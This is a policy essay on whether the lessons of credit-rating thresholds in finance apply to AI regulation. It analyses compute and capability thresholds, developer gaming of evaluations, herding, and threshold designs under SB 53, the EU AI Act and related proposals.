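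Reliance on ratings also went beyond legal requirements. Every pension fund in an OECD survey used ratings to manage its risks or assets, and more than 90% had formal guidelines to do so. The funds said the main obstacle to change was the lack of a suitable alternative. Almost all central banks still used ratings in some form, and the Basel Committee had concluded that its rules on banks' cash reserves could not work with market indicators alone.

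Market indicators have the same flaw as ratings when everyone uses them. The price of insuring a company's debt changes every day, but a rule requiring all banks to sell when that price passed a certain level would still make them sell together, and probably more often. The FSB warned authorities not to replace ratings with a small number of such measures, since this could lead to "substituted procyclicality and herd behaviour".

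A 2013 EU regulation set the goal of deleting all references to ratings used for regulatory purposes in EU law by 1 January 2020, provided that appropriate alternatives had been found and put in place. Ratings remained in use after the deadline, and the EU's version of the final Basel rules, most of which has applied since 2025 according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026), still lets banks use them.

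Banks' own models had looked like the obvious replacement for ratings. In 2010 the FSB wanted supervisors to encourage the internal-ratings-based approach, in which a bank calculates its capital requirement from its own estimates of default risk. Because a bank that estimates less risk needs less capital, the FSB also told supervisors to watch for estimates that understated the risk. By its 2014 review, the FSB was much less enthusiastic. It cited doubts about whether such models were reliable or comparable, and said that wider use of them was not in itself an alternative to ratings.

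The Basel Committee went further in *Basel III* (2017), reporting a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risks. At the height of the crisis, many people stopped believing banks' reported capital ratios. The committee restricted the use of models and required a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard method implies $100 million of capital and the bank's models imply $50 million, the bank must base its requirement on $72.5 million. In countries that allow ratings, the standard figure depends partly on them, so ratings now help determine how far a bank can lower its requirement by using its own models.

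### What happened when an insurance regulator switched

The best evidence on a replacement comes from American insurers. State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sorts bonds into six risk categories and sets a capital charge for each. Until 2009, ratings determined every bond's category. The NAIC then stopped using ratings for mortgage-backed securities without government backing, starting with home loans at the end of 2009 and adding commercial property loans a year later. It instead bought estimates of each security's expected loss from two investment managers, PIMCO and BlackRock.

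*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) covers insurers' holdings and trades from 2005 to 2015. The new capital requirement was roughly the expected loss minus the loss the insurer had already recorded. If PIMCO expected a security to lose 12% of its face value and an insurer carried it on its books at 90% of face value, the insurer had already recorded a 10% loss and needed capital for the other 2%. At 88%, it needed only the minimum charge, which was 0.4% of book value for a life insurer.

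Accounting rules had forced insurers to write most of these securities down to market prices after the crash, so the capital requirement on a typical holding fell almost to zero. That defeats the purpose of capital, which is to cover unexpected losses. If the security carried at 88% ended up losing a total of 25% of its face value, the insurer would have to cover another 13% with almost no capital set aside.

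Becker and colleagues estimated the total capital relief at more than $18 billion by 2010. By 2015, insurers needed about 92% less capital for these mortgage securities than the old rating-based rule would have required. They needed less capital per dollar of these securities than per dollar of their other bonds, although the mortgage securities were much riskier.

Insurers responded by keeping securities they would once have sold. Speculative-grade debt made up 2.6% of their mortgage securities on average from 2005 to 2008, 22% in 2009 after mass downgrades, and 34% in 2015. In the rest of their portfolios, where ratings still set the capital charge, the share stayed close to 5% throughout. A general taste for risk is therefore unlikely to explain the change, since it would probably have affected the same companies' other bonds too. Insurers also bought a larger share of new mortgage securities,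 especially the riskier ones, though few were issued in those years. In the version published in 2022, Becker and colleagues report that insurers short of money were more likely to keep downgraded securities.

The reform probably prevented the kind of forced selling described earlier. Under the old ratings-based rule, the capital requirement on these securities would have quadrupled in 2009, when insurers were losing money and investors were reluctant to give them more capital. But the relief also covered securities that insurers had not yet bought, which was not necessary to avoid a fire sale.

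The switch did not remove thresholds either. The NAIC kept its six categories, so a life insurer with a $100 million holding needed $1.3 million in capital if the gap between the holding's book value and its estimated value was just under 2.95% of book value, and $4.6 million if it was just over. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security when it landed in a category with a higher capital requirement, while property insurers barely reacted at four of the five cut-offs. The new system did make herding less likely, though probably not by design, because the gap depends on each insurer's own book value and the same security could be above a cut-off for one company and below it for another.

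The NAIC changed the measure and the amount of capital required at the same time, and most of the harm seems to come from the amount. Regulators could have added a margin for unexpected losses to PIMCO's estimates. Becker and colleagues see little improvement in the new measure, because both ratings and the new estimates describe average losses and give little information about disasters. They checked whether PIMCO's or BlackRock's own trading had influenced the estimates and found no sign of it.

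It is less clear why the NAIC set the charges so low. Large life insurers gained most, which fits the theory that influential companies shape the rules that govern them. It also fits the simpler explanation that regulators feared a fire sale and these insurers happened to own the most mortgage securities. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, changing the measure made a large cut in capital requirements look like a technical correction to "flawed ratings".

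### Where ratings remain in 2026

Insurers' corporate bonds, municipal bonds and most other securitised debt stayed on the rating-based system. The NAIC has since divided the schedule into smaller steps, but the rating still determines which step applies. The main worry now is private credit, loans that investment firms make directly to companies and often sell on to insurers. Many of these loans carry a private letter rating, which an agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors.

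Outsiders can't compare a private rating with the borrower's later performance or with a rival agency's opinion, which weakens one of the few checks on overly generous ratings. The insurer still gets the lower capital charge that a generous rating brings. Sidley's *Regulatory Update* (2026), a law firm's account of the NAIC's March meeting, notes that a surge in filings of these ratings has strained the office that handles them. The US Treasury has also asked insurance regulators about the consistency of private credit ratings, according to Capstone's *Insurers’ Increasing Exposure to Private Credit Attracts Regulators’ Scrutiny*.

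The NAIC has responded by adding discretion on top of the ratings. A new framework lets regulators challenge a rating, in limited circumstances, if it would produce a capital requirement that does not match the risk. This could catch the worst cases while keeping a system that covers a vast number of bonds. It also means that an insurer may buy a bond expecting one charge and later face another, and that companies can argue with an official about charges that previously came straight from a table.

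The NAIC plans to use its own modelling instead of ratings for collateralised loan obligations, which are pools of company loans cut into tranches. Recamara reports in *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights* that the NAIC has postponed the change again, to 31 December 2026, to refine the method.

In March 2026, American regulators also proposed a new version of the bank capital framework. The law firm Cadwalader (2026) counted many more questions about securitised debt in it than in the 2023 or 2013 proposals, and found no target date for a final rule.

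## Does the lesson from credit ratings apply to AI?

Finance regulators moved away from rating thresholds because of gaming, forced selling and shocks, though some of the replacements caused new trouble. Whether AI lawmakers should avoid fixed thresholds too depends on how closely their thresholds resemble the old rating rules. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. A company's duties or costs jump when a measured value crosses the threshold.
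2. The companies under the rule can influence that value.
3. Many other organisations act on the same value.
4. Crossings cluster at moments when they do the most harm.
5. A workable alternative does better than the threshold.

Each harm depends on only some of these premises. Boundary gaming requires a jump in duties and some control over the measure. Herding requires a jump and many organisations reacting to it. A procyclical shock requires herding at a bad moment. The advice to keep fixed thresholds out of law also depends on the last premise, because a faulty rule may still be the best one available.

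### Do duties jump far enough to matter?

California's SB 53 sets no particular safety standard and mainly requires large developers to follow a plan they write themselves. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, praised the law for requiring disclosure instead of approval before release. It also worried that the quarterly risk summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed, would become a formality. Because these duties are light, crossing the law's threshold may not produce a cliff effect.

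Small costs can still change behaviour, though. Crossing $10 billion in assets cost American banks only 0.41% of their annual profits, and some banks stayed smaller to avoid it. The cost of staying below a compute threshold can be estimated in a similar way. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the computing power for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same value to a model, and the developer would normally train until more compute no longer paid for itself. Stopping at the threshold then costs the developer S × (ln r − 1 + 1/r), where S is the cost of its preferred run and r is that run's compute divided by the threshold.

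| Preferred training run | Cost of that run ($m) | Loss from stopping at 10^26 ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 77 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 84 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 105 | 7.6 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 140 | 27 |
| 10^27 | 700 | 980 |

If the duties cost $1 million, they would deter a developer that wanted to go 10% over the threshold but not one that wanted to go 20% over. That range is narrow because Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a pace at which a developer covers 20% in about seven weeks. Some leading models now use roughly 10^27 operations, and no reporting requirement would lead their developers to stop at a tenth of that.

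The band is wider in Europe because the duties are heavier than California's and the losses from staying under the threshold are smaller. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 costs a tenth as much as one at California's, so every loss in the table shrinks to a tenth. Duties costing $3 million would be enough to keep a developer under the European threshold even if its preferred run was twice that size.

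Capability thresholds already have larger consequences, but only inside company policies. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical level of cyberattack capability. A statute that delayed a release because of a test score would impose a similar burden by law. Lawmakers could also attach a large jump in obligations to a compute threshold, as in the Senate bill that would make developers above 10^26 hand over model weights on request.

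### Can developers influence the measure?

An issuer that disliked its credit rating could pay for another opinion. A compute total is a count rather than an opinion, and Heim and Koessler argue that it is hard to get around. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, so avoiding the duties this way also removes some of the danger. A developer might, however, lower a benchmark score without changing the model much. Companies that rent out computing power could also confirm a compute total without seeing the model's design or training data.

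Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, because it would probably get caught.

The rules for counting compute are easier to dispute than the count itself. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 primer from the AI developer Cohere, lists uncertainty about how to calculate FLOPs among the weaknesses of compute thresholds and warns that developers might game the thresholds instead of reducing risk. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. California also counts later training. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore below 10^26 under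 their method and above it under California's.

This difference matters more as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Critics also say that a compute threshold rewards developers for training with less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes this argument but notes that startups, universities and most Chinese companies already have an obvious reason to use less. The law probably adds little incentive for them.

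Capability thresholds are much more exposed to manipulation than credit-rating thresholds. An issuer could choose among agencies, but it still had to persuade one of them, and each agency had other customers and a reputation to protect. Moody's kept ranking borrowers in the right order even after its standards slipped. A developer that tests its own model has a sharper conflict of interest because it acts as both issuer and agency.

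Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that AI companies' published capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it difficult for third parties to verify that a model has crossed one or to compare what the companies require.

Developers do face one check that rating agencies mostly escaped. Outside researchers can start testing a model the day it is released, whereas a bad rating on a ten-year bond could take years to show. But this check comes only after release, and it works poorly when safeguards hide the capabilities in question. President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed the second problem by defining dangerous models to include those with safeguards meant to keep users from the unsafe capabilities.

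### Does anyone else act on the same number?

When a bond lost investment grade, insurers needed more capital to keep it and some funds had to sell it. Nothing similar happens when a model's training crosses 10^26 operations. Customers can keep using the model, no contract requires them to stop, and it works as well as before. A model also doesn't have hundreds of owners who might all sell at once.

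The small number of covered companies, perhaps five to eight under SB 53, is another reason to doubt that herding will occur, but a limited one. Kumar and Manning expect the number of covered models to keep growing. The damage from herding also depends on how many organisations rely on the measure and how easily they can switch. Investors could replace one downgraded bond with thousands of others, but if a handful of developers supplied most of the market and a new test put all their models over a threshold on the same day, customers would have few alternatives.

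So far, only legislatures are acting on a shared number. In late 2025 the states' approaches were diverging. Reason Foundation pointed to a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would have covered any company that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation asked states to align their definitions to spare developers a dozen sets of rules. New York and Illinois have since matched California's two thresholds, but the added duties fall only on the developer, not on its customers.

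Anterola and colleagues warn that without common minimum thresholds, companies may compete by lowering their standards. Common thresholds would address that, but they would also create a shared trigger, which the companies' differing definitions now prevent.

### Do crossings come at bad moments?

Credit ratings fall and recover, and many fall at once in recessions, when the affected companies and banks have the least cash. AI capability mostly rises, and a developer whose model crosses a threshold has usually just built something better, so it takes on the new duties when it can best afford them. A model's compute total also can't fall, which rules out repeated downgrades like AIG's, where each one helped cause the next.

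A fixed compute threshold has a different timing problem, because it loosens as algorithms become more efficient. Reason Foundation cites a historical pattern of algorithms becoming twice as efficient about every 16 months. On that trend, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when California passed its law would need half as many 16 months later and a tenth as many after about four and a half years.

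A fixed compute threshold also loosens fastest when progress is fastest. If training efficiency doubled every eight months, the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in a little over two years. The loosening is therefore procyclical, but unlike a wave of downgrades, it is gradual and unannounced. The low compute totals of most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the loosening has begun.

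Capability thresholds would not loosen in this way, because a better algorithm raises a model's score along with its capability. Instead, many models could suddenly cross a threshold at around the same time. No AI threshold has yet caused a measurable shock, though, so this premise is still a forecast.

### The case for a fixed threshold

Supporters of fixed thresholds see them as a way to limit regulation. Transformer described a two-stage system in which regulators use compute to pick out the few models worth testing, then restrict a model only if the tests show it is dangerous.

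Suppose companies release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a proper evaluation costs $1 million. Testing every model costs $1 billion. Testing only the 30 models above a compute threshold costs $30 million, but if nine of the dangerous models are among them, one is missed. Whether the savings justify that depends on how much harm the missed model could do. These numbers are invented, but any rule that skips the first stage involves the same tradeoff between the cost of testing and the risk of missing a dangerous model. Transformer argued that startups could not afford to test every model.

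The filter has to work early, and a developer can estimate its compute before training starts. Capability results come later, and user numbers are available only after release. Heim and Koessler therefore consider compute the best first filter, though they call it a very crude proxy for risk. A compute filter also gives companies certainty. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when a definition is vague, some companies comply unnecessarily, out of caution, while others break the rules by accident and are punished. Anthropic did not have this certainty before the suspension order of June 2026.

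How well a threshold protects small developers depends on where it is set. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a draft federal bill that would set it at 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argues that this is about a hundred times below the leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

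The prediction is exaggerated, since most software companies don't train large models, but the trend is real. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and they cite evidence that computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, the run would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture-capital firm a16z argues for using revenue instead, which would protect the startups it invests in but also exempt capable laboratories that sell nothing.

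A fixed threshold can become both too broad and too narrow over time, because cheaper computing brings small companies over it while better algorithms let dangerous models stay under it. In comments on California's policy, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called this combination "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result". It expected legislators to leave out any way of updating the threshold unless somebody championed one.

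Supporters also expect lobbying to influence a numerical threshold less than it influences an official's discretion. The history of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, only partly supports this. According to LawAI, the version that the state Senate passed covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The performance clause would have kept the law up to date as algorithms improved.

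After stakeholders argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed that clause and added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million. With these changes, the bill would have covered fewer models over time rather than more. A regulator could have updated the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

The numerical threshold did not prevent lobbying, which took place while legislators were writing the definition. But a fixed threshold makes a private exemption harder to win afterwards, and anyone can compare the two versions of the bill. Lobbying over an official's judgement of a single model would be much harder to see.

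The remaining argument is that a company that decides what risk to accept after it has built a valuable model has an incentive to accept more. Koessler and colleagues write that setting risk thresholds helps prevent such motivated reasoning and make sure that companies act on their risk estimates. But a commitment binds a company only if the company can't rewrite it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and cited competition, which is the kind of pressure the promise was supposed to withstand. This is a stronger argument for putting thresholds in law rather than company policy than for using any particular measure.

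### The case for judgement

Principle-based regulation states an aim, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and leaves developers to work out how to meet it under a regulator's supervision. Rule-based regulation specifies what developers must do, such as test a model by a fixed protocol. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat these as the ends of a spectrum and recommend starting near the principles end. Under their proposal, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, governments would urgently build up expertise, and the requirements would become more specific as people learned what works.

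They admit that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, but they worry that rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for their view, because it fell outside SB 53's precise list of reportable incidents, while a broad duty to report serious safety failures would probably have covered it. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

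Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if the assumptions behind their advice fail. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

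Regulating by principle is weakest when a company's incentives differ from the public's and the regulator knows less than the company does. Banking supervisors were in this position when they relied on banks' own risk models, and the Basel Committee eventually restricted those models. Close supervision could solve the problem, but until governments hire the people to do it, a company could satisfy a principle with a well-written document.

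The assumption that companies can handle uncertainty is reasonable for OpenAI and much less so for a startup with ten employees. Regulators can therefore usefully combine principles with a compute threshold that determines which companies have to meet them. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold in this way. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they pose, but the user count does not determine what platforms must do about those risks.

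In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk but think Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. They propose that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, while a better one can justify heavier duties. Precautions triggered by a compute threshold should be removable if tests show that the model doesn't need them.

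If lawmakers followed this advice, Hooker's criticism would be a weak objection to a threshold that triggers notification and testing. It would be a strong objection to the Senate bill, which requires developers to hand over model weights based on the same crude measure. The advice also limits the cliff effect, because requirements increase only slightly at the threshold that tracks danger least well. The next stage would be no easier, since regulators would still need capability tests that developers can't manipulate.

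### What experts think

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about many of these points in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average score |
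| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds based on capability should exist | 1.13 |
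| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts clearly expected companies to influence the measure. They were less sure that some thresholds should use compute, and they disagreed with each other more about this than about any other statement in the survey. Their average response was 0.00 on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should be automatically barred from release. They preferred to have thresholds set by panels of governments, companies, academics and others (1.08) rather than by governments alone (−0.42).

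Opinions also differed by employer. Private-sector respondents slightly disagreed that compute should be used to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others agreed (0.79). This comparison seems to rest on only about 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, judging by the five averages reported for each group, which are all multiples of 1/12 and 1/33 respectively.

Of the 45 participants in a public consultation, 19 valued compute as an early indicator of capability, and 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, three thought compute alone was sufficient, and four strongly opposed using it.

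Schuett and colleagues caution that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so their questions may have implied that they are. The survey also predates the American state laws. It supports the premise about influence over the measure but gives no evidence on herding or sudden shocks, which its statements did not cover.

### Which premises hold

| Premise | Compute thresholds | Capability thresholds |
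| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties jump | Slightly under the state laws, more in Europe | Sharply in some company policies; no law does this yet |
| Companies can influence the measure | Only a little, mainly through what counts | Yes, because developers choose and run most tests |
| Many others act on it | Legislatures copy the number, but customers don't react to it | Not yet |
| Crossings cluster at bad moments | No, but the threshold loosens fastest when progress is fastest | Plausible but untested |
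| A better alternative exists | Not for a first filter | Probably, if outsiders can check the judgement |

The lesson from credit ratings applies only weakly to current compute thresholds. The duties they trigger are light, training compute is hard to fake, and crossing a threshold doesn't force anyone to sell assets, as a ratings downgrade can. The main defect of compute thresholds is that they go out of date, which was not the main complaint against ratings. The comparison would be much closer if lawmakers attached expensive duties to the same thresholds, as the Senate bill would.

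The assumptions behind boundary gaming hold most strongly for capability thresholds. Developers control the tests, and a law that required costly safeguards at a fixed score would make their costs jump at that score. A score would probably be a worse trigger than a credit rating was, because the company that benefits from a low result would often run the test itself. Judgement looks better than a fixed score mainly because no test is yet reliable enough to replace it, and that advantage would shrink if independent testing improved.

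Whether capability thresholds would cause herding and procyclical shocks is untested, because no insurer, large customer or government has yet made a single score an automatic condition. If one did, the first thing to watch would be how many contracts copied the score.

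## Threshold designs that soften the cliff

A legislature that needs a threshold can still choose how much changes when a model crosses it and who may overrule the result. Several AI laws and proposals already soften the cliff. Most of the methods rely more on judgement, so they work only if regulators or outside assessors are competent.

### Splitting the jump into steps

In the worked example, duties costing $30 million begin at a score of 50. Each point is worth $4 million to the developer, so it avoids every score from 50 to 57.5. If lawmakers instead split these duties into three parts, each costing $10 million, and apply them at 50, 55 and 60, the developer avoids a range of 10/4 = 2.5 points at each threshold. Those ranges are 50 to 52.5, 55 to 57.5 and 60 to 62.5.

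Those stretches still add up to 7.5 points. If ten models would otherwise have scored in each one-point band, 75 developers hold back under either rule. Replacing the single threshold with three steps cuts the average number of points they give up from 3.75 to 1.25 and the maximum from 7.5 to 2.5.

Steps also let regulators use a more accurate test. With a single threshold, measurement noise had to reach 3 points to remove the incentive to stop just below it, but 1 point is enough for each step. For a model 3 points from a threshold, reducing the noise from 3 points to 1 cuts the chance that the test puts it on the wrong side from 16% to 0.1%.

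Herding might weaken too. If some customers copied the threshold at 50 and others copied 55 or 60, they would not all drop a model on the same day.

Phasing in duties between scores of 50 and 60, instead of applying them all at 50, gives models in that range lighter duties. If a model at 50 can guide a novice through the last step of making a weapon, applying a third of the safeguards at that score is not enough. Lawmakers could put the steps at 40, 45 and 50, so that the full duties apply at 50, but then some harmless models would face some of them. Some duties also can't be split, since half-protecting a model's weights against theft achieves little.

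In November 2026, California's advisers recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California. Such standards would shrink the jump at the threshold by raising costs below it. If every developer in the example already paid $10 million to meet the baseline, crossing 50 would add only $20 million and the gap would fall to 5 points. But a small company that earns $1 million a point would pay the same $10 million, a quarter of the value of a model scoring 40.

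### A margin below the real limit

Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 50, and regulators start the full duties at 45 to be safe. The developer now avoids scores from 45 to 52.5. The cliff has moved down five points but is as large as before.

Setting the threshold at 45, five points below the danger line of 50, reduces the damage from measurement error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, a model truly at 53 has a 16% chance of measuring below 50 but only a 0.4% chance of measuring below 45. If its developer could run the test five times and submit the lowest score, the model's chance of escaping the duties would fall from about 58% to 2%. But a model truly at 47, which is below the danger line, would trigger the duties 75% of the time instead of 16%.

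A regulator that will accept a 5% chance of missing a model exactly at the limit needs a margin of 1.645 times the noise, or about 5 points at a noise level of 3 and 1.6 points at a noise level of 1. Spending more on the test to reduce noise therefore allows a narrower margin and fewer false alarms. A margin does little against a systematically low score. Claude Fable 5's safeguards lowered its science score by nearly 38 points, more than any reasonable margin would cover.

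An early-warning threshold triggers a cheap duty below the limit, while the expensive duties still begin at the limit. Google DeepMind's policy includes an early-warning level. In the example, extra testing costing $2 million could begin at 45 and the other $28 million of duties at 50.

| Rule | Scores the developer avoids | Most it would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30m at 50 | 50 to 57.5 | 7.5 points |
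| $10m each at 50, 55 and 60 | 50 to 52.5, 55 to 57.5, 60 to 62.5 | 2.5 points |
| $30m at 45 | 45 to 52.5 | 7.5 points |
| $2m at 45 and $28m at 50 | 45 to 45.5, 50 to 57 | 7 points |

The early warning barely changes the incentive to game the limit. It helps with shocks because evaluators and the developer can prepare before the expensive duties take effect. A sudden jump in capability could still carry a model past both thresholds between tests.

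### A presumption that a regulator can overturn

The EU's AI Act softens its compute threshold in both directions. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk, which helps when cheaper computing pushes harmless models over the line. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which helps when better algorithms let dangerous models stay under it.

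Designation also weakens the incentive to game the threshold. If a developer in the worked example that stopped just under 50 had an even chance of being designated, stopping would save it $15 million on average instead of $30 million, and the gap would halve to 3.75 points. The incentive weakens only if developers believe the regulator will use its power to designate.

Deciding one model at a time also makes it less likely that many models will change status together, although customers who copied the Commission's list would still react to each decision. In a boom, the Commission could respond to new evidence without waiting for a new law.

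These designs need staff to run them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 40 more models will cross 10^25 FLOP in 2027. A provider that contests the presumption will bring its own test results, and officials who can't check them will have to either accept the claim or refuse it without good reasons. Companies near the threshold will also be somewhat less certain whether the rules apply to them, and lobbying will move from the public drafting of the law to meetings about individual models.

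### Several kinds of evidence instead of one score

Regulators can act on any single alarming result, which misses few dangerous models but raises many false alarms. Alternatively, they can weigh all the evidence together, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. This raises fewer false alarms but leaves more room for argument.

A compromise could follow the Basel Committee's one-way check on ratings, which can raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it. A test score would set an AI developer's minimum duties, and other evidence, such as a successful attack by expert testers, could add to them. The developer would then gain less from a flattering score, since one bad finding elsewhere would still add duties.

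If a rule applies only when dangerous capabilities are found, a developer has a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this objection to every rule triggered by dangerous capabilities in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They call the incentives "quite perverse" because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. The remedy is to have someone else do part of the looking. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed giving an independent evaluator access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review stating where it disagrees.

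A published review also contains no single number for insurers and customers to copy, so herding is less likely than with a score. However, two competent evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model, and a court would find either conclusion harder to enforce than a score of 50.

### Thresholds that move

The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its standard rises as they improve. The Center for Data Innovation similarly argues that Congress should direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop a dynamic definition of frontier models. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks, consult companies, and update it regularly.

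A relative definition keeps the number of covered models small in Kumar and Manning's forecast. It also makes gaming the threshold harder, because a developer can't be sure where it will be when its model is finished.

A threshold tied to the largest training run can release a model from the rules because of what another company builds, even though the model is no less dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and it covers a company whose model took 2 × 10^26. A rival then trains a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises to 4 × 10^26, and the first company's model drops out of the rules although its capabilities haven't changed. Several models could drop out together, and the rules would loosen fastest during a boom. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping a model under the rules once it has qualified,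 but the list of covered models would then grow every year.

The Center proposes basing the definition on capability, which would avoid counting compute but bring back the problems of testing. A shared measure such as perplexity would not solve these problems, because companies can choose the text they measure it on.

The simpler approach is to keep a fixed number and revise it on a schedule. If algorithms kept improving at their historical pace, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10^25 after two years to keep covering the same capability. If they improved twice as fast, it would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^25. With a review every two years, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the threshold could therefore become eight times too high between reviews, and that version lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

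Lawmakers could also write the expected decline into the statute, so that the threshold falls each year unless a regulator stops it. Inaction would favour coverage, and a company that wanted a higher figure would have to argue for it in public. But the schedule would be only as accurate as the forecast it was based on, and a falling threshold would cover more small developers unless the law also exempted them by size.

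Revising a threshold leaves the jump in obligations as large as before. It can also add a new kind of gaming, since a developer that expects a lower threshold in January has a reason to release its model in December.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample definition covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company qualifies, the rules would apply to its activities as a whole.

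One argument for softening the threshold is that training compute is hard to define. A training run may fail halfway and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so a model whose final version took 8 × 10^25 FLOP may have used another 3 × 10^25 on work that the developer discarded. That model crosses a 10^26 threshold only if the law counts the discarded work. Developers also use models to write training data for other models, and future models may keep learning after release, which would blur the difference between training and use. States could define training compute differently and so cover different models with the same threshold.

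They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might guard its training secrets badly, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. They think a model-based law will struggle to define a new model, since developers constantly adjust existing ones. A company-based law could require regular reports on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any of a company's systems, with an extra report before a decision that adds substantial risk.

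The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have tests for common control in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their spending test would also cover a laboratory that sells nothing, which California's revenue threshold does not.

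A spending threshold is still a notch, so companies may stay just below it, as American banks did with a threshold of $10 billion in assets. Suppose that duties cost $30 million a year, that each doubling of research spending adds the same value, and that companies normally spend until an extra dollar returns less than a dollar. A company that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and about $1.25 billion then does better to stop at the $1 billion threshold. This hardly matters at the leading developers' pace of growth, because a company whose spending doubles every year passes through that range in about four months. It could matter for a company whose growth has slowed.

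A threshold based on research spending should reduce herding, because customers can't tell from a company's research budget whether one of its models has become dangerous. But if investment collapsed, a company's spending could fall below $1 billion, and the rules would stop applying while it still had dangerous models and was laying off the people who looked after them. The FRONTIER Act would delay this by counting spending over 36 months, and a law could keep a company covered for as long as it held such models.

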